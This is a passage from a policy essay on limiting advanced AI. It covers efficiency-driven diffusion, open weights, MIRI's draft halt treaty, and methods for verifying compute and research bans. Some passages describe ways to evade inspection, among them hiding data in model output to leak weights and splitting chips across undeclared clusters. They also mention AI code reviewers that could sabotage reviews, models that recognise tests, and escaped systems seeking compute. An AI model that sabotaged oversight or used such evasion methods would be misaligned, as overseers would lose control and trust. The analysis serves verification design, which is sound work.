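A fixed threshold does keep one use. It still picks out the largest training runs, which are the likeliest to produce something new.

### What efficiency does for the leaders

Cheaper training also helps the companies that are already ahead. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, wrote a model's performance as

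p = f_a(f_h(i)),

where i is the money spent on computing, f_h turns money into operations at current chip prices, and f_a turns operations into performance. Both functions improve over time. One result is an "access effect", in which a given performance costs less and more people can afford it. Training an image classifier to 93 per cent accuracy on a standard test cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. The other is a "performance effect", in which a given budget buys a better model. If a small developer can now do what the leader did two years ago, the leader can use the same improvements to do something nobody has done before.

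The cost of reaching a given AI capability falls faster than the computation required, because chips also improve. Pilz and colleagues cite a finding that the number of operations a dollar buys on AI chips doubles about every two years. Combined with even the lowest estimate of algorithmic progress, this improvement cuts the cost of a given capability by a factor of about 4.2 a year, so matching a $100 million training run would cost $10 million after 1.6 years.

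In the simplest version of this model, a developer with a tenth of the leader's computation lags by the time it takes the computation requirement to fall tenfold. That is 2.1 years if the requirement falls by a factor of 3 each year, and about seven months if it falls by a factor of 60. The measured lag of open-weight models is only about four months, although they can be trained with roughly a tenth of the computation. For example, Epoch AI's figure for Kimi K2.5 is about an eleventh of its speculative figure for GPT-5. Copying and distillation probably explain part of the difference between the predicted and measured lags. Benchmark scores that overstate open-weight models' abilities and closed models that haven't been released may explain the rest.

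Pilz and colleagues concluded that the biggest spenders will usually reach a dangerous capability first. This gives society some time to prepare before others can reproduce it, provided that the leaders test for the danger and report what they find. However, they allowed that a specialised model that helps design biological weapons might need little computation, since AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, took only about 10^20 FLOP. They also noted that the lead shrinks when extra performance stops being useful, as it did with reading handwritten digits, because followers keep improving after the leaders can gain little more.

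Whether to release a model's weights is therefore a question of timing as well as principle. If a laboratory releases the weights of a frontier model, the preparation period for that model ends the same day. Much less preparation time is lost if the model is already a year behind the frontier.

### The case for openness

People who favour open weights point to their benefits. A hospital can run an open-weight model without sending patients' records to another company. A business can adapt the model to its own work and be sure that the supplier will not change or retire it. Outside researchers can study the weights directly, which some safety research requires, including part of AISI's. Mark Zuckerberg made several of these arguments in a 2024 essay, *Open Source AI is the Path Forward*, and added that wide scrutiny makes models safer, though Meta later moved towards closed releases.

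Allowing only a few companies to hold the best models would also give those companies, and the governments able to pressure them, a great deal of power over everyone else. Narayanan and Kapoor raise this objection to nonproliferation, the policy of keeping powerful AI in few hands. They also think the policy makes society brittle, because a flaw in one of a handful of models would affect everyone who depends on it, and they doubt it can work while training keeps getting cheaper.

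Their doubt fits the evidence on costs and the number of publishers. According to Stanford's institute for human-centred AI, China's open-weight models come from a wide range of organisations that focus on using computation efficiently. If DeepSeek stopped publishing weights, Zhipu and Moonshot could still publish theirs.

The case for open weights is much stronger for most of today's models than for all possible models. Hospitals and researchers can get the benefits of open weights without anyone releasing a model that can design a pandemic, and a mistaken release cannot be undone.

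### Preparing society instead of restricting developers

If dangerous capabilities will spread anyway, society can try to reduce the harm they do. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi et al., 2024) argues that restricting developers becomes less feasible as their number grows, and that it blocks good uses along with bad ones. The paper proposes adding measures that avoid harmful uses, defend against them or remedy the damage. For instance, companies that make DNA to order can screen their customers' requests, so that someone with instructions for making a virus still cannot get the DNA they need. Narayanan and Kapoor call their version of this approach resilience, and prefer it partly because it is useful under many different assumptions about how AI will develop.

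Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, has a more technological version called "d/acc", or defensive acceleration. In *My techno-optimism* (2023), he proposed speeding up inventions that favour defenders, such as secure software, better vaccines and cleaner indoor air. He wanted protection that did not require putting anyone in charge of the world.

This approach has an advantage against misuse because attackers have an older or weaker model, while defenders can have the newest one. Defenders can use it to find and repair software flaws before equally capable models become freely available. AISI describes the lag of open-weight models as a window for doing so.

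Defenders must also get fixes to users before attackers exploit the flaws. In October 2026, Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 had turned security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks on six releases, at roughly $1,000 each. The browser's developers had published the fixes but not yet shipped them to users, so attackers could have exploited flaws that the defenders had found first. Narayanan and Kapoor regard slow adoption as a protection against AI, but it also delays defences, and a six-month warning does not help a hospital that takes a year to install an update.

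Biological attacks are harder still to defend against. Pilz and colleagues point out that even a very capable model may not easily find a cure for a toxic agent that a somewhat weaker one designed. They conclude that governments may have to prevent the spread of capabilities that strongly favour attackers.

Defenders' main advantage against misuse is having better models than criminals who use older ones. Superintelligence would remove that advantage, because the danger would come from the newest and most capable system itself. Pilz and colleagues note that defenders could hardly rely on advanced models that are themselves difficult to control. Even if a careful developer recognises that a system is uncontrollable and leaves it switched off, falling costs will eventually let a less careful one build it.

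Preparation would still help in some cases. An escaped system has to find computers to run on and people or machines to do its work, and secure software and DNA order screening make that harder for AI systems, as they do for criminals. These measures could stop a system somewhat above human ability, or at least slow it down until people notice. They are much less likely to work against a system that is substantially better than humans at all cognitive tasks, including finding weaknesses that the defenders missed. Developers could also use their own superintelligence to defend everyone against later ones, a gentler version of Yudkowsky's pivotal act, but both would require solving alignment first.

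Buterin also considered measures beyond defence. In *d/acc: one year later* (2025), he suggested that if stronger measures proved necessary, governments should be able to cut the world's available computing power by 90 to 99 per cent for a year or two, to give people more time to prepare.

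## A draft treaty to halt superintelligence

Researchers at MIRI have drafted an international agreement for a much longer halt than Buterin's, possibly lasting decades. It would restrict both large training runs and research into better methods. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) present its fifteen articles, with commentary, in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They call many of its numbers best guesses that would need further study.

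### What the draft would ban

The main limits apply to the computation in a single training run:

- training above 10^24 FLOP is illegal;
- training between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP needs approval in advance, and inspectors monitor it;
- training below 10^22 FLOP needs no permission;
- people may keep using models that existed before the agreement, but may not give them more than 10^23 FLOP of further training.

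The last rule makes an allowance for models that already exist. By mid-2025, developers had trained between 50 and 100 models with more than 10^24 FLOP, and nobody can withdraw the ones whose weights are public.

A developer seeking approval has to let inspectors examine its code and data. American and Chinese inspectors at the site must both agree in writing before training starts. They also check that the code uses only methods on an approved list, so an unfamiliar algorithm would be evidence of banned research. The agreement's technical staff can make exceptions for uses such as self-driving cars and medicine, even for training runs above 10^24 FLOP.

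Any group of chips with more computing power than 16 H100s would have to be in a declared, monitored facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so few individuals own that many. Sixteen H100s using 8-bit arithmetic at half their peak speed would need about a week to perform 10^22 operations and two years to perform 10^24. Countries would have 120 days to register their larger clusters, and inspectors would track new chips from the factory onwards.

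These limits would become less effective each year if algorithms kept improving, so the draft also restricts research. The restrictions cover work that would make general-purpose AI more capable or much cheaper to train, allow training across scattered computers, or produce better AI chips. Scher and colleagues cite the US Atomic Energy Act of 1946, which makes some nuclear information secret from the moment anyone produces it. American courts have never settled whether that is constitutional.

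MIRI admits it does not yet have a good working definition of restricted research. The draft permits research on specific applications, but such work can produce general methods. The transformer, the design behind nearly all of today's language models, first appeared in a 2017 paper on machine translation. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer cut the computation needed for a given capability about sevenfold.

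The choice of 10^24 FLOP is also uncertain. MIRI's *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement* explains that the team would rather limit capabilities directly, but developers can measure those only after training, when it may be too late. The team calls the threshold a gamble that nobody could train a superintelligence with 10^24 FLOP and the methods available when the halt begins. A run of that size costs around a million dollars. The team chose a low number partly because it expected the agreement to take effect one or two years later. If efficiency grows tenfold a year, a run of 10^24 FLOP in late 2026 can already achieve what required 10^25 when the draft appeared.

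### A council of two

An Executive Council would govern the agreement, with the United States and China as its first members. According to MIRI's *Summary* of May 2026, they might remain the only ones. The council would appoint the head of a Coalition Technical Body, which would track chips, oversee training and propose changes to the rules. In an emergency the head could change a threshold immediately, but the change would lapse after thirty days unless the council approved it. Other member countries could suggest amendments but not vote on them.

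Council decisions require consensus, so China and the United States each have a veto. Under the present wording, either could block a short-notice inspection of a suspicious site on its own territory, or a finding that it had broken the rules. The other would then have to rely on its own intelligence services, which would receive everything the technical body collects. An earlier version, which Scher (2025) described in the talk *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, gave a bigger role to an international agency modelled on the one that inspects nuclear sites. The published draft is probably easier for two governments that distrust each other to accept, but it gives other countries less reason to trust the result.

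### Sanctions, force and withdrawal

If a country or group appeared to be building superintelligence, members would normally start with sanctions, asset freezes, visa bans or an appeal to the United Nations Security Council. If those failed, or there was no time for them, a member could take "protective actions", including cyberattacks on the project, seizure of its chips and, as a last resort, military strikes on its data centres. That member would have to state its reasons publicly, limit harm to civilians and stop once the threat had ended. Other members would promise not to retaliate against actions that met these conditions.

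A member needs credible evidence before it attacks, but not the council's permission. The council reviews the attack afterwards. This recreates the unilateralist's curse, because if twenty governments are watching the same data centre, the one that most overestimates the danger may bomb it. Requiring several governments to agree first would reduce the risk of a mistaken attack but also slow the response to a real threat.

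Scher and colleagues think stating the rules openly would deter violators and make abuse harder. MIRI expects leaders who share its view of the danger to destroy another country's AI infrastructure if necessary, even if that country would see the attack as grounds for war. But the treaty's promise not to retaliate binds only members, and a government that stayed out because it thought the danger imaginary would see the attack as ordinary aggression. The draft's main military precedents are attacks on Iraq and Iran, neither of which had nuclear weapons. North Korea, which has them, has faced sanctions instead. The threat of force is therefore most believable against weak countries and least against the United States and China, which have most of the chips.

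A member may leave after giving twelve months' notice, during which it must hand over or disable its large chip clusters and chipmaking equipment. A government that is leaving in order to race has strong reason to refuse, and the other members would then have to rely on the threat of force. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that sanctions did not stop North Korea's weapons programme after it left the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT). They suggest that negotiators could add stronger barriers, such as switches that let the United States and China permanently shut down each other's clusters.

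Such a breakout could be fast because the draft leaves existing chips in use. A data centre with 100,000 H100-equivalents, running as above, could perform 10^24 operations in under three hours and 10^27 in about four months. Scher and colleagues estimate that if countries dismantled the chips and the factories that make them, a violator might need a decade or more to rebuild. They decided against this because people would lose the AI services they already have. The council could limit yearly chip production to keep stockpiles from growing, but researchers would keep their knowledge, and any secret progress during the halt would shorten a later race.

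### Countries and criminals outside the agreement

Scher and colleagues want a global halt because they think a smaller one would soon fail. They estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If the United States and China paused without enforcing the halt elsewhere, the next country would probably catch up in a couple of years. These estimates are for reaching the current frontier, and the researchers say it is unclear how much further away superintelligence is. A partial pause might delay superintelligence for longer than these figures suggest, because imitators would slow down once they had nobody left to copy.

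A country outside the treaty could weaken the halt without trying to build a superintelligence. It could hire researchers from member countries, develop cheaper training methods, or host a project that a member wanted to hide. Its companies could also undercut rivals that had to pay for monitoring. MIRI proposes both rewards and penalties. Countries that joined could use the coalition's computers for approved work, and richer members would help poorer ones with the cost. Countries that stayed out would get no advanced chips and might be unable to sell AI services to members.

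Denying chips to countries outside the treaty is the strongest part of this plan. If the United States, China and their close allies all joined, other countries would find it almost impossible to make state-of-the-art AI chips, and their existing chips would gradually wear out. Controlling people is harder. The draft forbids citizens of member countries from funding, teaching or assisting banned research anywhere, and MIRI would pay former AI developers to do safer work so that luring them abroad would cost more.

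MIRI hopes its treaty will achieve at least as much adherence as the NPT, which has 191 parties. Scher and colleagues note that the NPT generally gets credit for limiting the number of nuclear states. But India, Pakistan and Israel acquired nuclear weapons without joining, and North Korea did so after leaving. MIRI's treaty would not count as a success with four such exceptions, as most treaties would, because its premise is that nobody can be allowed to build a superintelligence even once.

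Criminal groups are a different problem, since they do not sign treaties or depend on trade agreements. One reader asked MIRI what would stop a Latin American drug cartel from buying unused chips and recruiting AI researchers who disliked the ban. MIRI replied that few chips would be unused, because businesses could still run today's models on monitored ones. It added that governments would pursue smugglers, and that the relatively few people who can build frontier models would face strong social pressure not to work for a cartel. This is a good answer with present methods, because a cartel would need thousands of chips, a large power supply and a team of specialists, and would have to hide them for months. It gets weaker as training gets cheaper, or if AI systems can replace the specialists.

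### Proposals with higher limits

The idea of a treaty limit on computation is older than the MIRI draft. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap for advanced artificial intelligence* (2023) proposed a worldwide moratorium on dangerous AI development and borrowed principles from the nuclear and chemical weapons treaties. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) describes a "Compute Pause Button", a set of rules and technical controls that would prevent training beyond a critical threshold.

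The physicist Anthony Aguirre gave an example with much higher limits in *Keep the Future Human* (2023). The US government would ask companies that are based in the United States, do business there or use American-made chips not to start training runs above 10^27 FLOP. Companies operating in the country would have to register runs above 10^25 FLOP. The table compares these levels with those in the MIRI draft. Its costs are scaled from MIRI's figure of a million dollars for 10^24 FLOP.

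| Computation in one run | Rule | Approximate cost | What a limit at this level would permit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^22 FLOP | MIRI draft: approval needed above this | $10,000 | Small models that seem harmless with current methods |
| 10^24 FLOP | MIRI draft: banned above this | $1 million | Models somewhat smaller than DeepSeek's V3 |
| 10^25 FLOP | Aguirre: registration above this | $10 million | V3 and Kimi K2.5, but not GPT-4 |
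| 10^27 FLOP | Aguirre: banned above this | $1 billion | Runs about 48 times the size of GPT-4's |

Aguirre's limit of 10^27 FLOP would let companies use about 15 times as much computation as Epoch AI's speculative figure for GPT-5, so they would have much less reason to oppose it than to oppose a halt at today's level. Inspectors would also find it easier to enforce, since a training run on 100,000 chips is far more noticeable than one on 1,000. Nobody knows how much computation a superintelligence requires. Aguirre's limit would prevent one while restricting AI development much less than MIRI's, but only if the requirement is above 10^27 FLOP.

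Aguirre's rules are stricter than MIRI's in two respects. If a developer distils a model from a larger one, the larger model's training counts towards the limit. The MIRI draft's definition of a training run has no such rule, although inspectors can examine the training data. Aguirre also limits the computation used to run a finished model to 10^20 FLOP per second, the peak output of about 100,000 H100s. The MIRI draft has no equivalent limit, because Scher and colleagues judged that existing models were not dangerous enough to need one and that controls on use would be more invasive.

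### A joint project instead of a halt

Governments could also run one advanced AI project together and forbid all others. Without rivals, the project would be under less pressure to cut precautions, and there would be one possible source of disaster instead of many. It could also keep building more capable models under supervision. Supporters of this approach think such models could help researchers solve alignment, and they worry that a halt lasting decades would collapse before researchers could solve it without them.

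A joint project would still need most of the provisions in the MIRI draft. Its members would have to find the world's chips, stop outsiders from training rival models and punish anyone who cheated. They would also have to agree on who controls a very powerful system. A member that left with a copy of the system's weights would have a much better start than one that left with only chips.

Scher and colleagues object that an international body would know no more than companies do about aligning advanced AI. They doubt that early human-level systems could quickly solve the problem, and think more capable ones might be too dangerous to trust. The choice between a long halt and a joint project therefore depends mainly on whether an AI system can be capable enough to help with alignment while people can still control it. If so, a long halt would give up valuable help; otherwise, a joint project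 would still lead to disaster, despite taking more care.

One plan could also follow the other. Scher and colleagues suggest that governments might end the halt once alignment researchers have had years of success and a globally monitored project is ready to proceed cautiously. This combination would be much easier to defend than a joint project with no safety conditions or a halt with no way to end.

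### What the halt would cost

The most obvious loss would be the good that better general models might do, for example in medical research. The draft would preserve today's models and encourage specialised AI, which would cover many current uses but not the discoveries that only a more capable general system could make. Businesses would also lose a great deal. Scher compares AI with the ozone-damaging chemicals that governments agreed to phase out under the Montreal Protocol of 1987. He says the market for those chemicals was around $10 billion and guesses that the AI industry is about 30 times larger, so opposition to a ban would probably be much stronger.

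Tracking chips and researchers would also give governments powers that they could abuse. Scher and colleagues would limit these powers by defining them narrowly, operating openly and sharing control among countries. They also argue that the present course is worse, since between one and ten people might end up controlling an aligned superintelligence. That comparison helps their case only if superintelligence is likely to arrive fairly soon. If it is a fairy tale, as Newport argues, people would live under extra surveillance for decades without any benefit.

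Much therefore depends on how likely the danger is. Scher and colleagues argue that even a 10 per cent chance of human extinction would justify a halt, because industries such as nuclear power spend heavily to prevent risks that are hundreds of times less likely. In a 2023 survey that they cite, 38 per cent of respondents at leading AI conferences put the chance of an extremely bad outcome at 10 per cent or more if somebody builds AI that outperforms people at every task, while most gave a lower figure. These figures are also opinions about a machine that does not exist, whereas nuclear engineers can base their estimates on decades of accidents and component failures. A government could reject the 10 per cent figure and still find the risk intolerable, but the less it trusts the figure, the less surveillance and military risk it should accept to reduce the danger.

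Scher and colleagues concede that a halt of about five years might greatly reduce the risk. They want an agreement that could last for decades because nobody knows how long alignment will take, and because governments would also need time to deal with unemployment, misuse and concentrated power. A five-year halt with an option to renew would be easier to accept, but it would give countries a fixed date by which to prepare for a new race.

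No government has yet agreed to any of this, and Trump has rejected even a slowdown. MIRI answers that political will often seems absent until a crisis or near miss suddenly creates it. It proposes that the United States and China start with smaller steps: promising not to use AI to attack critical infrastructure, tracking their own chips, warning each other of large training runs, and testing inspection methods together. Binding limits would come later. The early steps would be useful even if the full treaty never followed, because they would help either country detect a race that neither wanted.

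### How its own authors think it could fail

Scher and colleagues do not claim that the agreement would last as long as necessary. They name two main threats: a country that stays outside the agreement, and a secret project run by a member state. If leaders suspected such a project, they might abandon the agreement and build a superintelligence rather than let somebody else do it first.

MIRI guesses that 10,000 to 500,000 H100-equivalents would escape monitoring. At the speeds used above, even 10,000 could reach the 10^24 FLOP limit in just over a day, so the limit would hardly slow a secret project that had gathered them in one place. The agreement would then depend on inspectors finding the chips or the project lacking skilled researchers. Scher regards small data centres and secret research as two of the hardest things to check.

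New methods could also defeat the agreement. Scher and colleagues warn that a different approach to AI might need far less computation, or that developers might learn to get much more from a model after its initial training. Delay makes these failures more likely, because chips can spread and governments can build secret facilities in the meantime.

The most serious problem with delay is that AI systems could take over AI research. Inspectors would then have to check what existing models were doing on every large cluster, instead of concentrating on a limited number of human experts. When MIRI defended the draft, it thought AI systems were not yet driving AI progress. By September 2026, Amodei thought this had changed. If he is right, a halt that starts now would need controls on running models as well as on training them, and the 2025 draft largely tried to avoid controls on running models.

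## Finding hidden computing and checking declared computing

The MIRI draft works only if inspectors can find nearly all of the world's large groups of AI chips and tell what those chips are doing. In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) divide this work into three tasks: keeping monitored chips within the rules, tracking new chips from the factory into monitored sites, and finding hidden capacity, meaning chips outside any monitoring. They compared eight proposals for AI agreements and concluded that the proposals concentrate on the first task and neglect the other two. They expect the search for hidden capacity to fail first as smaller amounts of computation become dangerous.

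If inspectors cannot tell what a monitored site is doing, they can cut its power, and if they lose track of new chips, governments can shut the few factories that make them. There is no similar fallback for hidden computing, because nobody can switch off a site without knowing where it is. However, if inspectors tracked new chips perfectly, they would only have to look for chips hidden before the agreement began.

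### How many chips outsiders can trace

Public information shows who owns most of the world's frontier AI chips. Using Epoch AI's data, Koopmanschap and Barten report that researchers have traced 15.7 million of 20.2 million such chips to the company that owns them. Of the rest, about 1.1 million are in China and 3.4 million belong to a mixture of smaller companies and unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten think further work could trace many of these too, leaving around a million chips unaccounted for, which they treat as a rough upper limit on the size of a hidden cluster. That limit is too high to be reassuring, because a million H100s could perform 10^27 FLOP, the most that Aguirre's proposal would allow, in about a month.

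Locating the chips is harder than identifying their owners. Epoch AI looked only for large sites, and found the buildings that house just 15 per cent of the chips. Its researchers start with news reports, company documents and building permits, then check satellite images for the cooling equipment, backup generators and substations that Epoch AI considers typical of AI data centres. Its *AI Data Centers* catalogue covered 75 sites in August 2026. 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters* quotes Epoch AI's warning that it misses obscure sites, and that the many data centres below 100 megawatts (MW) could together provide a lot of computing power.

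Inspectors with legal powers would do better, because owners would have to declare their chips. The declarations would be hardest to check in China. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* calls the country's total an unanswered question, and smugglers have kept hundreds of thousands of chips out of the sales records inspectors would consult.

### What gives a data centre away

A data centre turns almost all of its electricity into heat, so cooling equipment is the best outward sign of one. A site with 10,000 H100-equivalents draws about 10 MW and usually needs large water chillers or a row of tall cooling towers, though the building may cover only 2,000 square metres. In the United States, 43 per cent of commercial buildings above 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, compared with 3 per cent of smaller ones, so a row of towers beside a small building looks unusual.

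Smaller sites look ordinary. A site with 1,000 H100-equivalents can use the same air-cooled chillers as a hospital or supermarket. A hundred H100-equivalents fit in a 12-metre container, whose cooling units resemble those on 43 per cent of American commercial buildings.

Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that satellites can usually reveal a site above 10 MW, and that detection becomes much harder below that size. Their figure depends on a single study, in which Joshua Clymer tested a program that looks for data centres. The program found every data centre above 10 MW and missed all four smaller ones (0.5, 0.5, 1.2 and 3.2 MW). Since the test included nothing between 3.2 and 10 MW, detection could begin to fail anywhere in that range. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that intelligence agencies may be able to find smaller sites than public researchers can.

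Better chips will make the problem worse, because they do more computation with the same power. Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* entry estimates that the Nebraska site had 199,000 H100-equivalents and 237 MW of computing equipment in September 2026, or about 8,400 H100-equivalents per 10 MW. It projects 904,000 H100-equivalents and 395 MW for the third quarter of 2028, which would be about 23,000 per 10 MW.

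Images taken from above also reveal little about a building's purpose. Scher and Thiergart (2025), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, doubt that satellites can distinguish AI data centres from other data centres. Infrared images may at least show that a data centre is running, because its temperature hardly changes during the day.

Electricity records provide a separate check, since most commercial buildings use much less power at night and data centres do not. But smelters, paper mills and cryptocurrency mines also run around the clock, and a load of 100 kilowatts would be normal for a cold-storage warehouse. Inspectors would have to get the records with the electricity company's help or through espionage, which *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil and colleagues, 2024) suggests. An owner who generates power on site would not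 appear in those records.

All of this assumes that the owner is not trying to hide the computing. Koopmanschap and Barten cannot rule out secret sites with 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, though they think the upper end would be difficult to conceal. Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser (2026), in *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?*, judged underwater sites much less practical for hiding than a mine or an ordinary-looking factory. Large training runs need constant repairs, which are very hard to make on the seabed, whereas a disguised factory can receive chips and technicians without attracting attention.

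### How quickly a hidden site could break the limit

The draft treaty bans training runs above 10^24 FLOP. An H100 can perform about 989 trillion operations per second in 16-bit arithmetic, according to the figures used by Scher and colleagues, and in practice about 40 per cent of that does useful work. This gives roughly 4 × 10^14 FLOP per second for each chip, so n chips need

10^24 / (n × 4 × 10^14) seconds

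to reach the limit. Developers can shorten this by using less precise 8-bit arithmetic. At half the peak speed, as in the draft's own estimates, the chips work about 2.5 times as fast.

| H100s | Approximate power | Time to reach 10^24 FLOP, 16-bit | Time to reach 10^24 FLOP, 8-bit | Outward appearance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 MW | 3 days | 1 day | Unusual cooling equipment, normally visible from space |
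| 1,000 | 1 MW | 29 days | 12 days | Chillers like those of a hospital |
| 100 | 100 kW | 10 months | 4 months | A shipping container |
| 16 | 16 kW | 5 years | 2 years | A few servers in a room |

Someone with a hundred chips in a container could therefore break the treaty in less than a year, but satellites can reliably detect only sites about a hundred times larger or more. Satellites would be better suited to enforcing a limit of around 10^26 FLOP, which 10,000 chips would take about ten months to reach.

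MIRI set the limit low to leave a margin of safety, so a hidden container would not necessarily produce a superintelligence. But that margin will shrink as training gets more efficient, making a hidden container a much more serious threat.

A violator could also divide its chips among many places. The draft requires owners to declare only clusters larger than 16 H100s, so 10,000 chips could be split into 625 clusters that need not be declared. To make it harder to combine such clusters, the drafters chose a network-speed limit of 25 gigabits per second, slower than the connections between AI chips but faster than almost any home internet service. MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* concedes that an evader might still gather thousands of chips this way and deny everything if inspectors found one cluster. Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025), in *Verification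 for International AI Governance*, make the deliberately pessimistic assumption that developers will be able to train large models across scattered sites with little loss of efficiency. If that is right, inspectors will have to cover small data centres as well as large ones.

### Checking what declared chips are doing

At a declared site, inspectors know where the chips are but still have to find out what the chips compute. Even an honest owner will not want to show them everything, because its code, weights and users' data are valuable secrets. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) separates two questions that inspectors would have to answer: whether the declared work is genuine and permitted, and whether the chips are also doing undeclared work.

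Inspectors could start by counting the chips and installing tamper-proof cameras. The owner would keep a full record of each computing job and give the inspectors a hash of it, a short string of characters calculated from the record. The hash does not reveal the record's contents, but it would no longer match if the owner later altered the record.

The inspectors would then choose some jobs at random. The owner would send the records of those jobs to a neutral data centre that both sides had inspected and from which neither could copy data. Computers there would rerun the jobs and report only whether the results matched and the jobs followed the rules.

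Inspectors would not have to rerun much. If a fraction p of the records is false, the probability that a random sample of k records includes at least one false record is 1 − (1 − p)^k. By sampling 3,200 records, inspectors have a 96 per cent chance of catching an owner who falsifies one record in a thousand, according to Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*. The same sample size is enough whether the site produces a million records or a billion.

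Inspectors cannot find an unrecorded job by rerunning the recorded ones. They could instead measure the site's power use, estimate how much computation it implies, and compare the result with the declared total. But at a large site, a small error in the estimate can hide a lot of computing. If the estimate for a site with 100,000 chips is wrong by 1 per cent, the work of 1,000 chips can go unnoticed, and those chips could reach the treaty's limit in 29 days. Baker and colleagues restrict their analysis to activities that use thousands of chips for several months, partly because inspectors may be unable to tell smaller violations from statistical noise.

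Network taps, which copy the data passing through a cable, are another source of evidence. Cankaya and colleagues designed one for the connections between a cluster and the outside world. It computes a hash of all the traffic, overwrites parts of each packet that could carry a secret message, and releases packets on a fixed schedule so that their timing cannot carry one either. Optical splitters give the owner and the inspectors separate copies of the signal to check, so neither side has to trust the other's electronics.

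This design makes it difficult to get the results of a secret job out of the building, but it does not directly stop the job from running. A lot of information could also still leak out, because an AI model's output can vary slightly when the same job runs again. Inspectors have to tolerate these small differences, and an owner could use them to hide about 0.1 bits of information in each token. If 200,000 chips each produced 2,000 tokens a second, the owner could smuggle out 40 megabits a second, enough to copy a one-terabyte model in under three days. Making the output exactly repeatable would close most of this leak. Inspectors would also have to make sure that the site had no concealed radio or extra cable.

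The chips could also produce evidence themselves. Some already support "confidential computing", which lets two parties run a program on private data and see only the result. Adding new monitoring features would be slow, since manufacturers would have to redesign their chips and owners would have to replace millions of old ones. A foreign government might also not trust the new chips, because nobody can check the full structure of a finished advanced chip without destroying it.

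### Which methods are ready

| Method | State of readiness | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Inspectors, interviews and whistleblowers | Available now | Accomplices may lie or keep quiet |
| Power measurements and sample reruns | Need more research and trusted computers | Small violations can hide in measurement errors |
| Network taps | Could take only months to build, but still need testing | Messages hidden in model output |
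| Existing on-chip security | Available on some chips | A capable state may break it |
| New on-chip monitoring | Several years away | Hard to design, trust and install widely |

Harack and colleagues judged in 2025 that governments could not yet verify compliance with rules about data-centre computing, but could do so after five years of serious effort. Baker and colleagues were also fairly optimistic about the long run, though they expected that violators could get around both on-chip and off-chip methods until engineers made substantial progress. Cankaya and colleagues have since proposed a more detailed design. They think a small team could build a demonstration device in a few months, but they have not tested one.

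A halt that began tomorrow would therefore have to rely mainly on people, cameras and the ability to cut power. Shutting down every site that inspectors did not understand would work, but it would end many of the AI services that the draft treaty is meant to preserve. Governments have to fund better monitoring before they reach an agreement, but they have less reason to do so while they think one is unlikely.

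*A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* argues that inspectors need to know more than how much computing went into training a model or what share of computing power goes to training. An owner could truthfully report that its chips had done no training all month, even though AI agents running on them had done banned research.

### Enforcing a ban on research

Research into better methods is much easier to hide than a large training run. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) cites a study of the algorithmic innovations in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, which found that about half of the innovations had needed fewer than 8 H100-equivalents to develop. A cluster of 8 is half the size of the largest one the draft leaves undeclared, and Scher knows of no method that could reliably find all such clusters worldwide.

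However, developers report that many ideas work in small models and fail in large ones, so a secret project running small experiments would eventually need more chips to find out which of its ideas were useful. The work also requires rare skills. Scher estimates that there are tens of thousands of relevant researchers, which is few enough for governments to watch. He guesses that criminal penalties would reduce research effort to between 1 and 10 per cent of its earlier level, though he calls the figure speculative. If progress were proportional to effort, a 20-year halt with 10 per cent of the effort remaining would still allow two years of progress at the old rate.

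Scher lists 28 measures that governments might use, in four groups:

- eight are for finding or deterring secret projects, including rewards for whistleblowers, intelligence gathering, search warrants and sting operations;
- twelve apply to declared organisations, such as resident auditors, monitoring software on work computers and automated reviews of code;
- five apply to declared chips, such as checks on the methods used in training and on what people ask models to do;
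- three aim to stop the spread of AI systems, algorithms and data that would help with banned research.

Five of the 28 prevent or discourage violations without revealing them, so they are not verification in the usual sense. Most of the others have obvious weaknesses. Polygraph tests are unreliable. Employees at a determined violator could sign false statements that they are doing no banned work. An AI system that reviews code might be tricked into missing a violation, or might sabotage the review. Tests for unexplained improvements in AI models require access to those models, and some models can now recognise when they are being tested. The Chemical Weapons Convention already gives inspectors a right to visit any site at short notice, but no government has ever invoked it.

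Scher considers whistleblowers and ordinary intelligence work the best ways to find secret projects. One model is the US Securities and Exchange Commission, which gives people who report financial crimes 10 to 30 per cent of the resulting penalties and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. For declared sites, he favours automated checks, with human review only when something looks suspicious.

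One of Scher's more promising ideas is to catch violators of a research ban when they try to use what they have learned. A secret team with a few chips might develop a better training method and then want a large cluster to exploit it. If the largest clusters were all monitored, reviewers could look for unfamiliar methods in the code that runs there. The team could still use its method on hidden chips, so he regards secret data centres as the hardest problem for a research ban too.

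AI agents make that problem harder. If a secret project employs hundreds of scientists, one of them might talk to a foreign government, but a project in which AI systems do the research needs far fewer people. It mainly needs chips and a copy of a capable model. Scher expects AI systems to do much of the research, and perhaps all of it, by the time any agreement takes effect.

Search warrants and reviews before publication would also give a government more powers that it could use against its political opponents. Limiting the ban to a short list of methods would reduce this danger, but researchers could then look for improvements not on the list.

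### What arms inspectors found and missed

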